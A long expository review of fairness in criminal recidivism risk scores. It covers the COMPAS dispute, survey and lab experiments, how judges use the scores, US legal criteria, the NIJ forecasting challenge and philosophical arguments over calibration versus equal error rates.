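When the separate models were equally accurate, participants rated systems with equal accuracy as fairer. When participants had no information about the separate models, they preferred the system that gave both races the higher accuracy. But when the separate models differed in accuracy by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. Its lead over the system that gave both races the average accuracy was statistically significant, but its lead over the one that gave both the higher accuracy was less certain.

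The second comparison is odd, because 88% for both races is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the separate models' figures as a reference point. Participants may also have doubted that a joint system could reach 88% for Race B when a model built for that race reached only 78%. Either way, the result doesn't show that people want a worse system for one group when a better one is available.

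The amount of data for each race also affected participants' answers. When the race with the less accurate model also had less data, participants had no significant preference among the three systems. When that race had more data, so that a shortage could not explain the accuracy gap, they were more inclined to keep the gap. They seem to have accepted a gap more readily when prediction looked harder for one race than when the developers might have collected too little data.

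This suggests that people might tolerate unequal error rates in criminal cases if they knew one group had a higher base rate. Infra-marginality produces such gaps even when a court applies one threshold to everyone. But Tong and colleagues didn't tell participants about base rates, because they feared this would confuse them, and they asked about accuracy, not false positives. A false positive in court can put someone in jail, and people may not accept more of these for one group just because its outcomes are harder to predict.

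In criminal justice, the cause of the difference is also disputed. Higher recorded reoffending among Black defendants may partly reflect where police make arrests. Someone who believes this could see the COMPAS data as closer to the cancer scenario with lopsided data, where support for keeping the gap was weak. Two people who both accept gaps when they are justified could then disagree about COMPAS because they disagree about policing.

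The sample is another reason for caution. Of the 380 people who began the survey, 194 finished it, and Tong and colleagues kept 85 after removing those who answered too fast, too uniformly or inconsistently. Most of the 85 rated their knowledge of machine learning above the middle of the scale. The statistical tests also treated ratings by the same person as if they came from different people, so the significance levels are approximate.

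People may also want to know how a defendant has changed. *Effort-aware Fairness* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment, using Maryland arrest data, in which participants gave more weight to the trend in a person's record than to its total. Someone whose five arrests were all years ago may seem to deserve a different prediction from someone arrested five times last year. None of the three main experiments could detect this concern, because the pictures showed only race, sex and outcomes, and the charts and tables showed only group averages.

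## What judges, lawyers and people using a risk score say and do

A judge who detains some defendants and releases others sorts people into the same four categories as a risk tool. Chouldechova's identity therefore applies to the judge's decisions too, and the definitions of fairness still conflict if the court stops using the score.

This is hard to check against real bail decisions, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Experimenters avoid the problem by choosing past defendants whose later records they have and asking people to predict what those defendants did.

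### People predicting without a score

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether 1,000 defendants from ProPublica's Broward County data would reoffend within two years. Participants read a short description of each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record. The description left out race for 400 participants and included it for another 400. Twenty people from each group judged each defendant, and the table gives the results of their majority votes.

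| | Accuracy | False positive rate: Black | False positive rate: white | False negative rate: Black | False negative rate: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People not told race | 67.0% | 37.1% | 27.2% | 29.2% | 40.3% |
| People told race | 66.5% | 40.0% | 26.2% | 30.1% | 42.1% |
| COMPAS | 65.2% | 40.4% | 25.4% | 30.9% | 47.9% |

People who had never seen a COMPAS score showed the same racial disparity in their predictions that ProPublica had found in COMPAS. Even those who didn't know a defendant's race had a false positive rate ten points higher for Black defendants, because they judged by facts such as prior offences, which differ between the groups. Their predictions didn't meet Northpointe's standard either, because, assuming the sample had Broward County's base rates, their positive predictions were right about 66% of the time for Black defendants and 58% for white defendants.

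The table overstates how accurately individuals predict. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, point out that people matched COMPAS only when their votes were combined. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that participants were told after each answer whether they had been right, which judges are not, and that people did considerably worse in studies without this feedback. Neither criticism suggests that a judge working alone would avoid the conflict between fairness definitions, since less accurate predictions tend to widen the gap in false positive rates.

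### People deciding with a calibrated score

Courts use scores as advice, so a fair score helps defendants only if the decisions people make with it are also fair. Green and Chen tested this with 554 Mechanical Turk workers. They built a risk tool from the records of 47,141 felony defendants whom courts in large US counties had released before trial. About 30% of them had missed court or been arrested again. The tool did not use race or sex, and it was well calibrated and about as accurate as COMPAS.

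Each participant read profiles of 25 defendants, which included race and sex, and estimated each defendant's risk in steps of ten percentage points. Some participants also saw the tool's score. All participants earned more for estimates closer to what had happened. A cut-off of 50% determined which estimates counted as positive predictions.

The false positive rate was 17.7% for people who didn't see the score, 14.8% for people who did and 10.1% for the score alone. Seeing the score therefore helped, but participants would have made fewer false positives by copying it. Those who saw it had a false positive rate of 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants. The rate was also higher for Black defendants among people who didn't see the score and for the score alone, so this gap doesn't show that participants misused the score.

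Participants raised the estimate above the score for 30.0% of Black defendants and 22.0% of white defendants, and lowered it for 29.2% of Black defendants and 37.2% of white defendants. On average, their estimates were 2.4 percentage points above the score for Black defendants and 0.2 points below it for white defendants. A calibrated score's average for each group must equal that group's base rate. If the tool's scores met this condition for these defendants, the participants' estimates were too high on average for Black defendants and therefore no longer calibrated.

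An invented example shows how such departures can affect error rates. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants all have a score of 40%, and 40 in each group would violate the terms of their release. A court that follows the score and detains people at 50% or above would release everyone. Suppose officials then raise the estimate to 50% for 30 of the Black defendants and 22 of the white ones, without any insight into who would violate. The court would wrongly detain about 18 of the 60 Black defendants who would have complied and about 13 of the 60 white defendants who would have. The officials' changes caused this gap, which the impossibility results did not force because the groups have equal base rates.

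Green and Chen found that participants tended to go above the score for defendants who were younger or had more prior arrests and convictions, although the tool had already counted those facts. This double counting may explain the departures. Black defendants had longer records on average, so it raised their estimates more often. Once the analysis accounted for these facts, race itself had no significant link to whether participants went above or below the score.

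A separate comparison did show a direct link with race. When the score was higher than the estimate people made unaided, it influenced participants' estimates 26% more for Black defendants than for white ones, but its influence was the same for both groups when it was lower. This evidence is weaker because the effect appeared only where the score was about ten points above the unaided estimate, and the average increase in participants' estimates was only about one percentage point larger for Black defendants.

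Participants' ratings of the tool's fairness were unrelated to the gap between groups in its false positive rates among the defendants they had seen. Each participant saw only 25 defendants, which gave them little evidence of a gap, but a judge who meets defendants one at a time may not be much better placed to notice one. Participants who said they were more confident made slightly worse predictions.

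### Showing people the bias in a model

A court could display a model's bias to people who can't see it for themselves. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white, who decided whether to grant parole to people based on COMPAS records. Every participant made some decisions unaided, some with an AI system's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the system's ethnic bias. The chart showed the difference in positive predictive value between groups and how much each input contributed to it.

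For each participant, the researchers calculated how differently they treated Black and white candidates on several measures, ignoring which group did better. They report that these differences were significantly smaller with the chart than in unaided decisions. For example, the average difference in false positive rates fell from 40 to 17 percentage points, although most of that drop occurred with the recommendation alone.

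But the number of decisions also changed between conditions, and that alone could produce the result. Someone who is right 60% of the time about both races will seldom be equally accurate for each over a handful of cases. This difference due to luck shrinks as the person makes more decisions. The last row of the table gives the average difference expected from luck alone at 60% accuracy, roughly the participants' accuracy throughout.

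| | Unaided | With recommendation | With recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average racial difference in accuracy | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Expected from luck alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues write that a simulation they ran before the experiment found no significant effect of the unequal numbers of decisions. The calculation above suggests that the unequal numbers did have an effect, large enough to explain the whole result without the chart. The experiment would need the same number of decisions in each condition to show whether the chart helps.

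They also report that participants' positive predictive value, the share of parole denials that were correct, rose from 45% unaided to 63% with the chart. This is doubtful for a similar reason. Half of the candidates reoffended and participants were right about 60% of the time, so most of their unaided denials, taken together, must have been correct. The 45% figure can only come from averaging percentages that are each based on very few denials.

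Even a sound version of this experiment couldn't show how people handle the conflict between fairness criteria. The researchers copied each criminal history across races and sexes, so every group had the same base rate. This was a sensible way to isolate people's own bias, but it allows equal error rates and equal predictive values to hold at the same time. With unequal base rates, a chart like this one could prompt people to equalise predictive values and so make the false positive rates diverge. The AI system was also imaginary. It was right exactly half the time, and its bias charts were randomly generated.

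### What happens to scores in real courts

Judges' decisions suggest that a score's statistical properties often don't carry over to the rulings made with it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised trial in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges saw the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation in some cases and not in others. When they saw it, they followed it 70% of the time, but their false positive and false negative rates for reoffending did not differ significantly between the two sets of cases. The result was the same across race and sex. A trial of this size could miss a small effect, but it gives no sign that the tool widened or narrowed the differences in error rates between these groups.

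A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment in every pretrial decision. Green and Chen report that the tool recommended immediate release without money bail for 90% of defendants. The share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then gradually fell. Racial disparities did not change.

Judges also don't seem to apply one consistent threshold of risk. In a study of bail decisions that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk instead of jailing only the next riskiest defendants. In simulations, an algorithm that ranked defendants by risk could have cut crime by up to 25%, or jailing by up to 42%, while reducing racial disparities. A court whose judges decide this way could improve on several measures at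 once before it had to trade one kind of fairness for another.

Race may be part of the reason judges depart from a recommendation. In Virginia, when judges departed from the tool's advice, Black defendants tended to get longer sentences, even after researchers controlled for other recorded facts. The reviewers suspect bias, although judges may have seen relevant facts that weren't in the data. Overriding a score can also be the right choice. In another study, of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they gave weight to aggravating circumstances it had missed.

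### What judges say about scores

Interviews help explain why the effects are so small. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large criminal courts, one each in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West of the United States. They made up 44% of the judges who handled pretrial hearings there. The hearings typically lasted about five minutes, and judges often had little more than an arrest report beforehand.

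Many judges valued the score because they were short of time and information, even when they doubted its accuracy. One found it useful only when it was very high or very low. Several disregarded it when it didn't match their own view of the case. For example, a judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia ignored a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because it was based on an old criminal record. Garcia also detained a man despite his low score, because the man had carried a gun with an extended magazine.

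A score's effects can't stay calibrated if judges use it this way. Whether the overrides harm one racial group more depends on whose scores judges override, which can't be determined from the interviews. Esthappan concludes that judges mostly cited scores to justify harsh decisions, but in some of the examples they cited scores to justify lenient ones. A judge called Hall, for instance, admitted citing a low score to release a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up.

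If a released defendant hurts someone, the judge may appear in the newspaper and, in two of the four courts, lose the next election. No comparable process exposes the mistake when a judge detains someone who would have done no harm. Judges therefore have an incentive to reduce false negatives in every group, even though this produces more false positives. This incentive doesn't determine how those false positives should be distributed between groups, which is what ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about.

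Some judges worried about unfairness between groups. A judge called Williams asked whether the local tool was "overvaluing things like unemployment", which is more common in some populations and doesn't necessarily make anyone dangerous. Williams could have been objecting to poor calibration, if unemployment predicts less crime in those populations than the tool assumes. Williams could equally have been objecting that those populations get more high scores, even if the scores are accurate. The interviews were about how judges use scores, so nobody asked Williams which objection mattered more.

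A larger survey is ambiguous in the same way. In January 2020, the National Judicial College, which trains judges, asked its alumni whether artificial intelligence "holds promise to remove bias from bail and sentencing decisions". In *Content Analysis of Judges’ Sentiments Toward Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment Tools*, Fine, Le and Miller (2023) report that 64% of the 381 responses were "no". They also divided the comments of 168 judges into 325 separate statements.

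| What the statement expressed | Number of statements |
|---|---|
| Only humans can weigh some qualities of a case | 84 |
| Doubts about the data or the programming | 73 |
| Judges must keep their discretion | 61 |
| AI would make bias worse | 26 |
| AI might help to reduce bias | 18 |

A statement could count under more than one heading. One judge predicted a "Bias In/Bias Out scenario" because past policing had given minorities longer records. This concern about the accuracy of the records applies whichever fairness criterion a court adopts.

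The question set a demanding standard, "remove bias", without defining bias. A judge could have answered "no" out of concern about unequal false positives, about scores that mean different things for different groups, or about computers having any role in court. Judges with strong opinions were probably also more likely to reply. Still, the survey shows that many judges share the public's preference for a human decision-maker.

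In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 63% of judges said they often or always agreed with pretrial risk scores, and 79% said their decisions were often or always consistent with the tool's recommendations. Judges can evidently doubt that algorithms will remove bias and still agree with them in most cases. Agreeing may also be easy for them if the score usually recommends what they would have done anyway.

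### Which criteria appear in the law

Judges might look to the law for a criterion, but it doesn't clearly choose one. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, searched the US Constitution, court decisions, statutes and regulations for three kinds of fairness that computer scientists use:

- procedural fairness, which concerns the inputs a tool may use and includes blindness;
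- group fairness, which requires some statistic to be equal across groups;
- individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar outcomes.

They found a constitutional basis for procedural fairness in the guarantee of due process, and for the other two kinds of fairness in the guarantee of equal protection. Statutes and regulations, however, contained only procedural and group fairness.

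Calibration and equal error rates both count as group fairness under this definition, so the finding that the law recognises group fairness doesn't help a court choose between them.

California has the most detailed fairness statute the researchers found. It requires information on a pretrial tool's risk levels and its "predictive accuracy", broken down by race and gender among other things. Such a report could leave out the disparity at issue in the COMPAS dispute, because COMPAS had nearly equal overall accuracy for Black and white defendants but very different false positive rates. The statute also does not require any rate to be equal across groups.

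Illinois forbids its statewide tool from discriminating by race, gender, education, socioeconomic status or neighbourhood. Nguyen and colleagues classify this as a rule about group fairness alone. The wording could also mean that the tool may not use those characteristics as inputs, but a tool that ignores them can still have unequal error rates across groups. A developer would need to know which reading a court would adopt.

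In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a law doesn't violate equal protection merely because it affects a larger proportion of one race. By that reasoning, a gap in false positive rates would be relevant evidence but wouldn't by itself make a tool unconstitutional. In an older line of cases, the court held that people who are "similarly situated should be treated alike".

If defendants with the same risk count as similarly situated, the legal principle of treating similarly situated people alike fits a single threshold on a calibrated score better than separate thresholds that equalise error rates. But the cases behind that principle weren't about risk scores, and they don't amount to a legal choice of calibration. A lawyer could also argue that two defendants who would both have stayed out of trouble are similarly situated, which would support equal false positive rates.

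Legal sources agree that a tool should not use race as an input, but they differ over sex and age. A Pennsylvania regulation expressly supports using both. Oregon's and Illinois's regulations list neither among their risk factors, and New Jersey's statute prohibits recommendations for pretrial release from discriminating by gender.

### An official choice of criterion

One government agency did pick a criterion and attach prize money to it. In 2021 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, held a Recidivism Forecasting Challenge. Contestants predicted who would be arrested again among people released on parole in Georgia. For the fairness prizes, the agency used the formula

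Score = (1 − Brier score) × (1 − |FPR_Black − FPR_white|)

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for a new arrest and 0 for none, so lower is better. FPR is the false positive rate, with forecasts of 50% or more counted as positive. The agency thus sided with ProPublica on one of the two error rates, the false positive rate. The formula does not penalize unequal false negative rates or predictive values.

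The scoring formula also determines how much accuracy a contestant can give up to equalize false positive rates without lowering their score. Suppose a set of forecasts has a Brier score of 0.19 and the false positive rates differ by five percentage points. The overall score is (1 − 0.19) × (1 − 0.05), or about 0.77. A contestant who closed the gap completely would score higher as long as the Brier score stayed below about 0.23.

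The contestant can easily do that by lowering every forecast above 50% to 49%. Nobody would then have a positive prediction, so both false positive rates would be zero. If one person in ten had both a true risk and a forecast of 60%, this change would raise the Brier score by only about 0.001, and the contestant's score would rise to about 0.81.

Mohler and Porter (2021), in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score in the NIJ recidivism forecasting challenge*, found that predicting that no one would reoffend did at least as well as more sophisticated methods. These predictions satisfy the NIJ's criterion, but a court could not use them to decide whom to detain. The formula therefore rewarded equal false positive rates without making contestants account for the practical consequences of achieving them.

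People who check whether existing tools work usually measure fairness by predictive parity instead, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. A review of 11 such validation studies found that pretrial tools generally performed similarly across racial and ethnic groups, although three studies found worse performance for defendants of colour. The reviewers note that their conclusion might have differed if the studies had measured equal error rates. Neither the contest nor the usual practice in validation studies is good evidence that the experts involved weighed both criteria and chose one.

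### Letting designers and experts see the trade-offs

In *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built a tool to help designers and users make such a choice knowingly. They trained many models on ProPublica's data, each making the errors as equal as possible for a given total number of errors. Users could move through the range of models and see how the numbers changed, either described in words or shown as dots sorted into the four outcome categories.

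Reducing the gap between Black and white defendants from 158 errors to 21 raised the total number of errors from 1,253 to 1,651. If those totals refer to all 3,000 defendants in the data set, the model with the smaller gap was wrong about 55% of them.

The researchers measured the gap in numbers of errors instead of rates because numbers are easier to explain, but this changes the criterion. With 1,500 defendants in each group and Broward County's base rates, 735 Black and 915 white defendants would not reoffend. If each group had 200 false positives, the false positive rate would be 27% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. When two groups of the same size have equal numbers of false positives and equal numbers of false negatives, predictions are equally accurate for both, but their error rates can still differ. The tool therefore offered a choice between fewer errors and more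 equal numbers of errors across groups, and it did not include calibration as an option.

Yu and colleagues tested the tool on 286 Mechanical Turk workers. Those who used it answered 56% to 66% of the questions about the trade-offs correctly, compared with 37% for those who answered without it. When users picked a model, 22% chose the one with the smallest racial gap, 17% chose the one with the fewest errors, and the rest chose something in between. Seeing the choices made 22% of users trust algorithmic predictions more and 25% trust them less. One user explained that researchers could apparently adjust the settings to get almost any result they wanted.

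Yu and colleagues interviewed six experts with backgrounds in criminal law, justice, public policy and statistics. No designers took part, despite the paper's title. All six experts learned to use the tool quickly and identified the trade-offs correctly. One thought it could help at the last stage of development, when a team picks a threshold or decides whether to use a model. Another cautioned that it could make a trade-off clear but couldn't resolve the moral question of where to draw the line. The interviews were about whether the tool was usable, and the paper doesn't report which models the experts preferred.

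In these studies, no judge or lawyer was asked to choose between a score that means the same thing for every group and one that has the same error rates for every group. Judges' doubts about algorithms, their frequent overrides and the wording of the law are compatible with either choice.

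## Whether public preference can settle the choice

Srivastava and colleagues wanted their experiment to do more than describe opinion. They argued that no simple, widely accepted moral principle settles which definition of fairness a tool should meet, and proposed to go by people's own judgement. Their argument has four steps:

1. The best definition depends on the setting, so a court and a hospital may need different ones.
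2. Predictions affect people's lives.
3. The right definition for a setting is therefore the one that matches people's idea of fairness there.
4. Experiments can find out which definition that is.

Srivastava and colleagues also give a practical reason for the third step. They think a theory of algorithmic fairness can benefit society only if it reflects people's sense of justice.

### Where the argument is weak

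The fourth step assumes that people share one idea of fairness for each setting. Harrison and colleagues found that participants were split in most conditions, which is one reason they object to letting a bare majority decide. The objection is especially serious in criminal justice. Black people are about 13% of the American population, so a definition could win easily in a representative survey even if every Black respondent opposed it.

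The second step is true, but it supports asking the people predictions affect, such as defendants, their families and victims of crime. In the 2019 experiment, 12% of participants were Black, 67% were between 25 and 40, and none had a personal stake in the algorithm they chose. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that people might answer differently if an algorithm could be used on them. Asking only those affected would not produce a neutral answer either, since a defendant benefits from a low score and a potential victim may benefit from someone else's detention.

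The third step, from what people prefer to which definition is right, is the hardest to defend. Even a unanimous survey would show only what people believe, and majorities have supported plainly unjust laws, including bans on interracial marriage. People also change their minds. In Nyarko and colleagues' experiment, people who had read a short argument were far less attached to a race-blind tool than people who hadn't. If public preference determined the right definition, reading a short argument could change which definition is right.

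Despite these objections, public views are still one input to a decision that also needs argument. Srivastava and colleagues take a similar view, calling their work "by no means a final verdict" and a first step towards involving the public. Surveys can reveal concerns that designers have missed, such as the complaint that a 35% false positive rate is too high even when it is equal across groups. A court can also learn from them that people will distrust a tool. But it would still need a reason other than public preference to choose between calibration and equal error rates.

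### A fair prediction that fails ten criteria

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, looks for a reason to choose among fairness criteria without consulting anyone's preferences. He describes a prediction that is obviously fair and checks which criteria it fails. If a perfectly fair prediction can fail a criterion, fairness doesn't require that criterion.

In his example, each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. Each coin is biased and has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses that chance as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. It ignores the room, and no other method could predict better.

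Room A has 12 people with 75% coins and 8 with 12.5% coins. Room B has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. In this table, heads is the positive prediction.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
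| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people who got heads | 69% | 52% |
| Average score of people who got tails | 31% | 48% |

The predictor meets only one of the eleven criteria that Hedden lists from the literature, calibration within groups. It fails the other ten because of infra-marginality. The chance of heads is further from 50% for room A's coins than for room B's, so room A's flips are easier to predict. The impossibility results can't explain the failures, because the two rooms have equal base rates.

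The example helps Northpointe less than one might expect, because the company defended COMPAS by pointing to similar positive predictive values, and the coin predictor also fails that test.

Hedden argues for calibration by imagining that a score of 60% meant different chances of heads in the two rooms. Anyone using the score would then have to adjust it for the room, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. He doesn't think calibration is enough for fairness, and he accepts that it can conflict with blindness. If he had to give up one, he would be inclined to give up blindness.

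Hedden also separates predictions from the decisions people make with them. A fair prediction can lead to an unjust decision, and the remedy may then lie outside the prediction, for example in criminal justice reform or in different detention thresholds for different groups. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still want a county to equalise false positive rates by changing the thresholds and not the scores.

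### Whether people are like coins

Hedden admits that the rooms in his example differ from races. Nobody has suffered oppression because of a room, and the room doesn't affect which coin a person gets. But he argues that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not always necessary for fairness. He is right, though a criterion could still be necessary for fairness in court.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) argue in *People are not coins* that a defendant's risk can't be measured through repeated trials, as a coin's bias can. Nobody can release the same defendant a thousand times, so the developers of a tool like COMPAS have to estimate risk from what similar people did.

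Viganò and colleagues think this makes a moral difference. They compare an insurer that sets a driver's premium from that driver's own record with one that also uses the records of other people of the same age. The second insurer makes the driver pay for other people's behaviour. This conflicts with the principle, defended by several philosophers, that we should treat people as individuals. Other considerations can outweigh the principle. For instance, an emergency doctor may use statistics about a patient's race if that improves the chance of saving them.

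On this view, predicting a defendant's behaviour from other people's data needs a justification. Public safety might provide one, but perhaps only if the harm from mistakes is proportionate between groups. Equal error rates could make it proportionate. Viganò and colleagues claim only that the coin example gives no reason to exclude any fairness criterion, and do not claim to know which one makes the harm proportionate.

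The reply shows that Hedden's argument leaves room for a further requirement, but gives little reason to think that requirement is equal error rates. If it is wrong to jail someone because of what other people did, it is still wrong when equal shares of Black and white non-reoffenders are jailed.

Hedden's paper also gives a second version of the example that is harder to answer. He imagines taking any calibrated tool, such as one that predicts reoffending, and randomly assigning the people it scores to two rooms. Error rates may differ between the rooms, but the tool is not unfair to anyone because of their room. This tool could base its predictions entirely on other people's data, so the important difference between the coin example and COMPAS seems to be the history and social meaning of race, more than the source of the data.

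Viganò and colleagues support their distinction partly with an interview study by Binns and colleagues. Some participants in that study accepted predictions based on a person's own past but objected to predictions based on other people. Here Viganò and colleagues use public opinion as evidence for one premise of a moral argument, a more limited role than Srivastava and colleagues gave it.

### Unequal error ratios as a warning

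Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues for considering errors when assessing fairness, but does not require equal error rates. She argues that equal predictive accuracy makes a score mean the same thing for each group, which concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant. She considers equal predictive accuracy a poor test of fairness because fairness usually concerns what the judge does.

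She proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. A court that accepts many wrongful detentions to avoid one wrongful release gives detention errors little weight. If it accepts a higher ratio for Black defendants than for white defendants, it may be giving Black defendants' liberty less weight.

In ProPublica's data, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and about half the false negative rate for white defendants. By Hellman's test, this difference in ratios is a reason to suspect unfairness, but she does not regard it as unfair in itself.

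This caution is needed because the ratios can differ even when a court weighs errors the same way for every group. In the earlier example of a court with one threshold for everyone, the ratio was 2.1 in the widely spread group and 0.2 in the bunched group. An unequal ratio is therefore a reason to inspect how a tool works and where its thresholds are. Hedden agrees that failing a criterion can be evidence of unfairness, and says the strength of this evidence depends on how many clear and unclear cases each group contains.

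Hellman adds that more accurate algorithms would reduce the problem. She thinks many people wrongly believe that the law forbids any use of race, and that this belief discourages designers from making tools as fair and accurate as they could be.

### When a lack of calibration is discrimination

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that whether fairness requires calibration depends on who uses the score and whom it can harm. They equate unfairness with wrongful discrimination and use the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition. Roughly, it means treating someone worse because they belong to a socially important group, when acts of that kind leave the group worse off.

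In the first case, Ann and Bob use a service that scores how likely each of them is to like a film. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. If the chance of liking a film is p, watching it is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. So both should watch a film when p is above 50%.

The scores are calibrated for women but not for men. If all values of p are equally common, Ann gains an average of 0.25 per recommendation. Suppose Bob's scores are always 20 points too high, capped at 100%. He then watches every film with a true chance above 30%, and his average gain falls to 0.21. If the service treats all men this way, it leaves men worse off than women and so discriminates against them.

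Equal error rates would not solve this. Men and women might choose the same number of films they should have skipped, but the men might have had a 10% chance of liking each of theirs and the women a 40% chance. The average loss per mistake would then be 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women.

In the second case, a judge uses the labels "high risk" and "low risk" to decide on parole. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm whenever the judge keeps someone in prison who would not have reoffended, and no harm otherwise. If men and women have equal false positive rates, non-reoffenders of both sexes suffer the same average harm. The labels may then mean different things for men and women without leaving either group worse off, so the judge does not discriminate.

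The second result depends on how one counts harm. With base rates of 50% and 30% and a false positive rate of 35% in both groups, the judge wrongly imprisons 175 of every 1,000 people in the higher-rate group and 245 of every 1,000 in the lower-rate group. Anyone who averages harm over everyone in each group would conclude that equal false positive rates leave the lower-rate group worse off. Loi and Heitz show that under this alternative, avoiding discrimination would still not require calibration, but it would not require equal false positive rates either.

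Courts resemble the second case more than the first, because defendants do not use the scores to make choices for themselves. This weakens the argument that fairness to defendants requires a score to mean the same thing for everyone. A judge may still need calibrated scores to protect the public, a goal that Loi and Heitz treat as separate from fairness.

Lippert-Rasmussen reaches a similar conclusion from ordinary practice in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*. He argues that we do not think a lack of calibration makes processes such as hiring unfairly biased, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

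In a hypothetical example, an interview passes 80% of suitable candidates and 20% of unsuitable ones in every group. If half of one group's candidates are suitable, 80% of those who pass will be suitable. If only 30% of another group's candidates are suitable, 63% of those who pass will be. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of suitability in the second group, yet few people would call the interview unfair for that reason.

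The interview is nearly the reverse of Hedden's coin example, in which a fair process is calibrated but has unequal error rates. The interview has equal error rates but is not calibrated. In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), Lippert-Rasmussen limits his claim to failures of calibration that result from different base rates, as in the interview. His claim does not cover a score that overstates one group's risk because of careless design. His argument also assumes that our present view of hiring is sound, and someone convinced by Hedden could decide that the interview is less fair than it seems.

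### What happens to people after a decision

Other critics think both sides of the COMPAS dispute pay too little attention to what detention does to people. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most fairness definitions reflect the interests of decision-makers. He would instead study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare within and between groups.

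Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, concludes more radically that courts should lower the risk scores of Black defendants, if they use such scores at all. She starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that equality means people can relate to one another as equals, which requires access to certain basic capabilities. Zhang argues that in an unjust society, detention damages this access more in Black communities. Lowering the scores would deliberately break calibration, and on her account equal error rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

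Zhang also cites studies linking even a few days of pretrial detention to more reoffending later. If detention causes some of that reoffending, a false positive harms the public as well as the defendant. A table that only covers outcomes up to the trial omits this harm to the public.

### Turning preferences into weights

If arguments leave several criteria standing, a court could try to combine them. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, let interested groups put weights on eight measures of fairness and then train a model to minimise

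prediction error − λ × (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w₈R₈)

Each R is a ratio of average predictions for the disadvantaged and privileged groups, so a value of 1 means equality. The weights w show how much each measure matters, and λ sets the importance of fairness as a whole. The eight measures come from three choices: whether to compare individuals or groups, whether to compare only people with similar records, and whether to include everyone or only people with the positive outcome.

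Rahman and colleagues tried this on the COMPAS data with three hypothetical interest groups. They chose each group's measure from published literature, without asking any real organisation. Their public safety advocates want reoffenders with similar numbers of prior offences to get similar predictions. The civil rights organisations want equal average predictions for each race, and the social workers want equal average predictions among people who reoffend.

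The table shows three compromises between the first two groups.

| Weight on public safety measure | Weight on civil rights measure | Public safety ratio | Civil rights ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.89 | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.92 | 95.7% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.68 | 0.94 | 96.3% |

Equal weights did not benefit the groups equally. A model with no fairness term already had a ratio of about 0.70 to 0.73 on measures of the first kind, so the public safety advocates gained nothing from equal weighting. Groups negotiating over weights would need to see the results of a weighting before agreeing to it.

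The accuracy figures are also hard to believe. The model with no fairness term was right 96.6% of the time, while COMPAS is right about 65% of the time and other models trained on the same data do only slightly better. Some of the inputs probably revealed whether the person had reoffended. Conflicts between accuracy and fairness may be much sharper in a model that has to predict reoffending without such inputs.

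The eight measures do not include calibration, so Northpointe's side of the dispute cannot receive any weight. When the formulas are applied to COMPAS, they also omit ProPublica's main concern, because the measures that use true outcomes are calculated only for people who reoffended. A court could add measures for both. It could also take its weights from a survey such as Bansak and Paulson's, but it would first have to decide whose answers count and whether to average them.

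### A court with three tools

Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, doubt that there is one right answer to find. They imagine a state court system choosing among three tools for pretrial release:

- Option A is fairly accurate, but more likely to overstate the risk of Black and male defendants.
- Option B has equal errors across race and sex, but is slightly less accurate for everyone.
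- Option C is as accurate as A and as even as B, but needs more sensitive personal data.

They complain that governments demand accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias without ranking them, and then criticise any tool that falls short on one. They argue that, unless the law says how to make a trade-off, almost any conscientious and well-considered choice is fair enough. A tool deserves criticism if its developers could fix a fault without making something else much worse. They also advise asking first whether a decision needs to distinguish between people at all, and comparing a tool with the human decisions it would replace.

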